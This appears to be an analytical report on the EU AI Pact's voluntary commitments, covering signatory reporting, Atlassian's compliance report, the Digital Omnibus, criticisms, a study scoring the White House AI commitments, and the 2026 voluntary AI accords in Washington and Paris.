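Any estimate of the share of companies that reported on time is a guess, because the Commission has not said how many reports were due. The 105 reports came from fewer than half of the 230 signatories, but a company's report is due only twelve months after the AI Office publishes that company's commitments, and many signatories had joined too recently. If only the 115 or so companies from the first ceremony had to report by December 2025, about 91% of them did. Any such percentage would measure only whether companies sent in a report, which they can do without having kept their pledges.

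The Commission's claim that all signatories have initiated internal processes could be true even if some have not met their commitments. For example, a company that has asked its lawyers to list its AI systems has initiated a process, but it doesn't meet the commitment until it has the list. The Commission also had reports from fewer than half of the signatories, and it does not explain how it knew about the rest.

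The European Commission's statements about companies' extra efforts are inconsistent. On its page about the Pact, the Commission writes that over half of the companies have pledged additional commitments, such as human oversight. According to the December review, more than half have gone beyond their commitments by taking on such measures. In the summary of achievements, the Commission instead credits more than half with contributing to a collection of literacy practices, helping small companies and adapting GDPR procedures. These could be three overlapping groups or one group loosely described. Only the first statement clearly refers to the Pact's optional commitments, and it concerns pledges rather than results.

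### One company's report

The Commission's page about the Pact has a video of testimonies but no full reports, so readers have to look for them on the companies' own websites. Atlassian's *From Pledges to Practice* is the clearest example. Atlassian, which makes the workplace software Jira and Trello, took on the three core commitments and two optional ones: informing deployers about its AI systems and making sure users know when they are dealing with AI.

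Atlassian's main tool is an internal assessment called a Responsible Technology Review. Teams describe the purpose, risks and benefits of an AI project, and a working group checks what they submit. Atlassian had completed more than 175 of these reviews. Developers must complete one before they can access the large AI models they use to build products. If a project could count as high-risk, reviewers work with the team to change it so that it does not. Atlassian has also changed its terms of use to forbid customers from using its AI for high-risk purposes.

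The mapping exercise may have had a practical effect. Atlassian uses it to keep its AI out of the high-risk category, which means fewer sensitive uses of that AI and fewer legal duties for the company.

Some of the report is unflattering, which makes it more credible. Customers could not always find the information Atlassian had written for them. When the software blocked a request, users did not always understand why, and some kept trying variations. Atlassian also describes a three-level "AI School" to improve literacy and reports that roughly 90% of participants said it advanced their understanding, but it does not say how many of its more than 13,000 staff took part.

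The larger problem is that the report has few dates, so a reader cannot tell how many of Atlassian's reviews came after September 2024, let alone how many happened because of the Pact. Atlassian published the principles behind the reviews in 2023, before any company had signed the Pact.

### By-products, including a change to the law

Companies that never signed the Pact can also use some of its results. Signatories' experiences went into the Commission's repository of AI literacy practices, where other organisations can look for ideas. The Commission also says that the webinars "directly informed" the AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law, and the Single Information Platform, a website that collects guidance on it. The Commission does not say what either service would have lacked without the Pact.

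The signatories' feedback on the law may matter more. They told the Commission about their compliance problems and the financial burden. The Commission says this contributed to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus and, in its summary, lists it among the Pact's main achievements. The proposal came out before the first reports were due, so the Commission must have received much of the feedback earlier or by other routes.

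The Pact arguably worked as intended here. Companies that prepared early told the Commission what was delaying them, and the Commission proposed changes before the high-risk rules applied.

The less flattering view is that the Pact, which was meant to encourage early compliance, helped the case for delaying it. The signatories had an interest in lighter rules, and most were technology companies. People who might be harmed by a faulty hiring or credit-scoring system had no equivalent role in Pillar II. The Commission has not published the feedback or said which amendments it influenced, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies described real obstacles or merely costs they disliked.

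The favourable view is more convincing on the delay, because there was independent evidence that the standards were late. The proposal to remove companies' AI literacy duty is harder to explain, because the Commission reported strong progress on literacy in December, only weeks after making the proposal. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* warned clients that the future of the duty was uncertain. The signatories' success does not suggest that the duty was unworkable, although smaller companies outside the Pact may have found it harder to meet.

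The feedback was only one of several influences. Another was the companies that publicly called for a pause. Not everyone who wanted lighter rules thought the Omnibus delivered them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

### Criticisms and replies

Few outsiders have assessed the Pact. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) advises healthcare organisations to join it for peer learning, support and visibility, but does not measure its effects. Fortune (2025) reported that a group of Members of the European Parliament accused the AI Office in March 2025 of presenting mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary", but they were objecting to a draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI rather than to the Pact. Neither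 they nor civil society groups appear to have published an evaluation of the Pact, so the main criticisms come largely from press coverage and research on similar schemes.

The oldest criticism of the Pact is that its pledges are not binding. Before the pledges were written, Liboreiro expected this to limit the Pact's effect. Breton argued in 2023 that an early, voluntary arrangement could provide "some elements of protection" while legislators finished their work, with binding rules to follow. This argument weakened when the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules.

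Critics can also point to missing developers such as Meta and Anthropic, although the Pact excludes general-purpose models and the Act will apply to these companies whether they sign or not. The absence of deployers in sensitive fields is arguably a bigger gap. Brodersen and colleagues wanted hospitals to prepare early, but the Commission's July 2026 list includes several health technology companies and no organisation recognisable by name as a hospital.

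Another objection is that signing brings companies good publicity but requires little of them. The Commission would reply that publicity is the incentive, and that a public promise gives customers and journalists something to hold a company to. But they can do that only if they know what the company promised and what it did, and the Commission has published neither in a form that lets people compare companies. Brodersen and colleagues warn that preparing for the Act can turn into "box ticking" that creates only an appearance of compliance. They were writing about the Act in general, but the risk is greater in a scheme where nobody checks whether companies do what they promised.

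The hardest criticism to answer is that the signatories would have prepared anyway, and some of them almost say so. Cisco wrote that the commitments "align closely" with its "longstanding approach", and listed a human rights commitment from 2018, AI principles from 2022 and an impact assessment process from 2023. SAS, a data and AI company, said its work on the pledged subjects was "already well underway" when it signed.

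Some evidence does suggest that the Pact has made a difference. Atlassian wrote in a blog post about its report that taking part had "prompted" it to look closely at its existing governance programmes, and the Commission remarked that some companies sped up their plans after talking to others. Both are modest claims from parties that want the Pact to look useful. A better test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Researchers could use the delay to the high-risk rules to do this. The delay gives companies that were preparing only for the legal deadline a reason to slow down, so researchers could check whether signatories slowed down less than the others.

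### What an independent check looks like

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, which are comparable to the Pact's pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. They then searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 items, and the whole team settled the rest.

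The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments before they signed, and the same may be true of the companies that signed the Pact.

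Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, because Palantir scored zero in one passage and full marks in the table of results. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them did not develop models that produce such content and mostly got their points automatically. The Pact has the same problem, because a signatory with no high-risk systems can fulfil the mapping pledge with an empty list.

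Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing, and it may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Where commitments were vague, the researchers had to score generously. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The scores also do not show whether companies acted because of the commitments.

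The researchers also disagreed with some companies' accounts of themselves. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who report security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. The companies also wrote the 105 reports to the AI Office, which is a reason to treat those reports with caution. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found a similar weakness on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Of 1,394 English documentation pages that mentioned the Act, 1,128 did so mainly in short statements about who was responsible for compliance, rather than how anyone achieved it.

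### Could somebody do the same for the Pact?

Wang and colleagues faulted the White House commitments for being essentially the same for every company. The Pact avoids this by having separate lists of commitments for developers and deployers. It also asks for a report, much as they recommend. But it does not specify what counts as success or enable the public to verify the results, both of which they also recommend.

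A rough test on Atlassian's report shows what is possible. The questions in the table are illustrations and not official criteria.

| Commitment | Possible question | Answer from Atlassian's report |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance strategy | Does the company have a procedure for approving AI uses? | Yes, the reviews |
| Mapping of high-risk systems | Has it completed a list of systems in high-risk areas? | Unclear; it describes the method and says its uses are typically not high-risk |
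| AI literacy | Does it offer training suited to different roles? | Yes, at three levels |
| Information for deployers | Does it explain the limits of its AI features? | Yes, in published disclosures |
| Telling users about AI | Do its products show when AI is in use? | Yes, through icons, labels and a warning to verify results |

Four of the five answers are fairly clear, and anybody could check the last two against the products. The unclear answer concerns the commitment most closely tied to the high-risk rules. To repeat the exercise for all signatories, researchers would need a list of each company's commitments and dated reports with enough detail to separate new work from old. For mapping, a company could publish how many systems it had examined and how many it considered high-risk without revealing trade secrets.

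### Comparison with the accords of autumn 2026

Two newer voluntary agreements deal with the most advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

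The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it, but Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

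On paper, the promises of outside auditing and testing are stronger than anything in the Pact, which relies on companies to describe their own work. But neither accord prepares companies for a matching law with a fixed start date. The White House text says only that it may "make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord's lack of legal force with the fines the same companies face in the EU. A company that neglects its Pact pledges can later be fined for breaking the Act if it is still unprepared when the high-risk rules apply to its systems.
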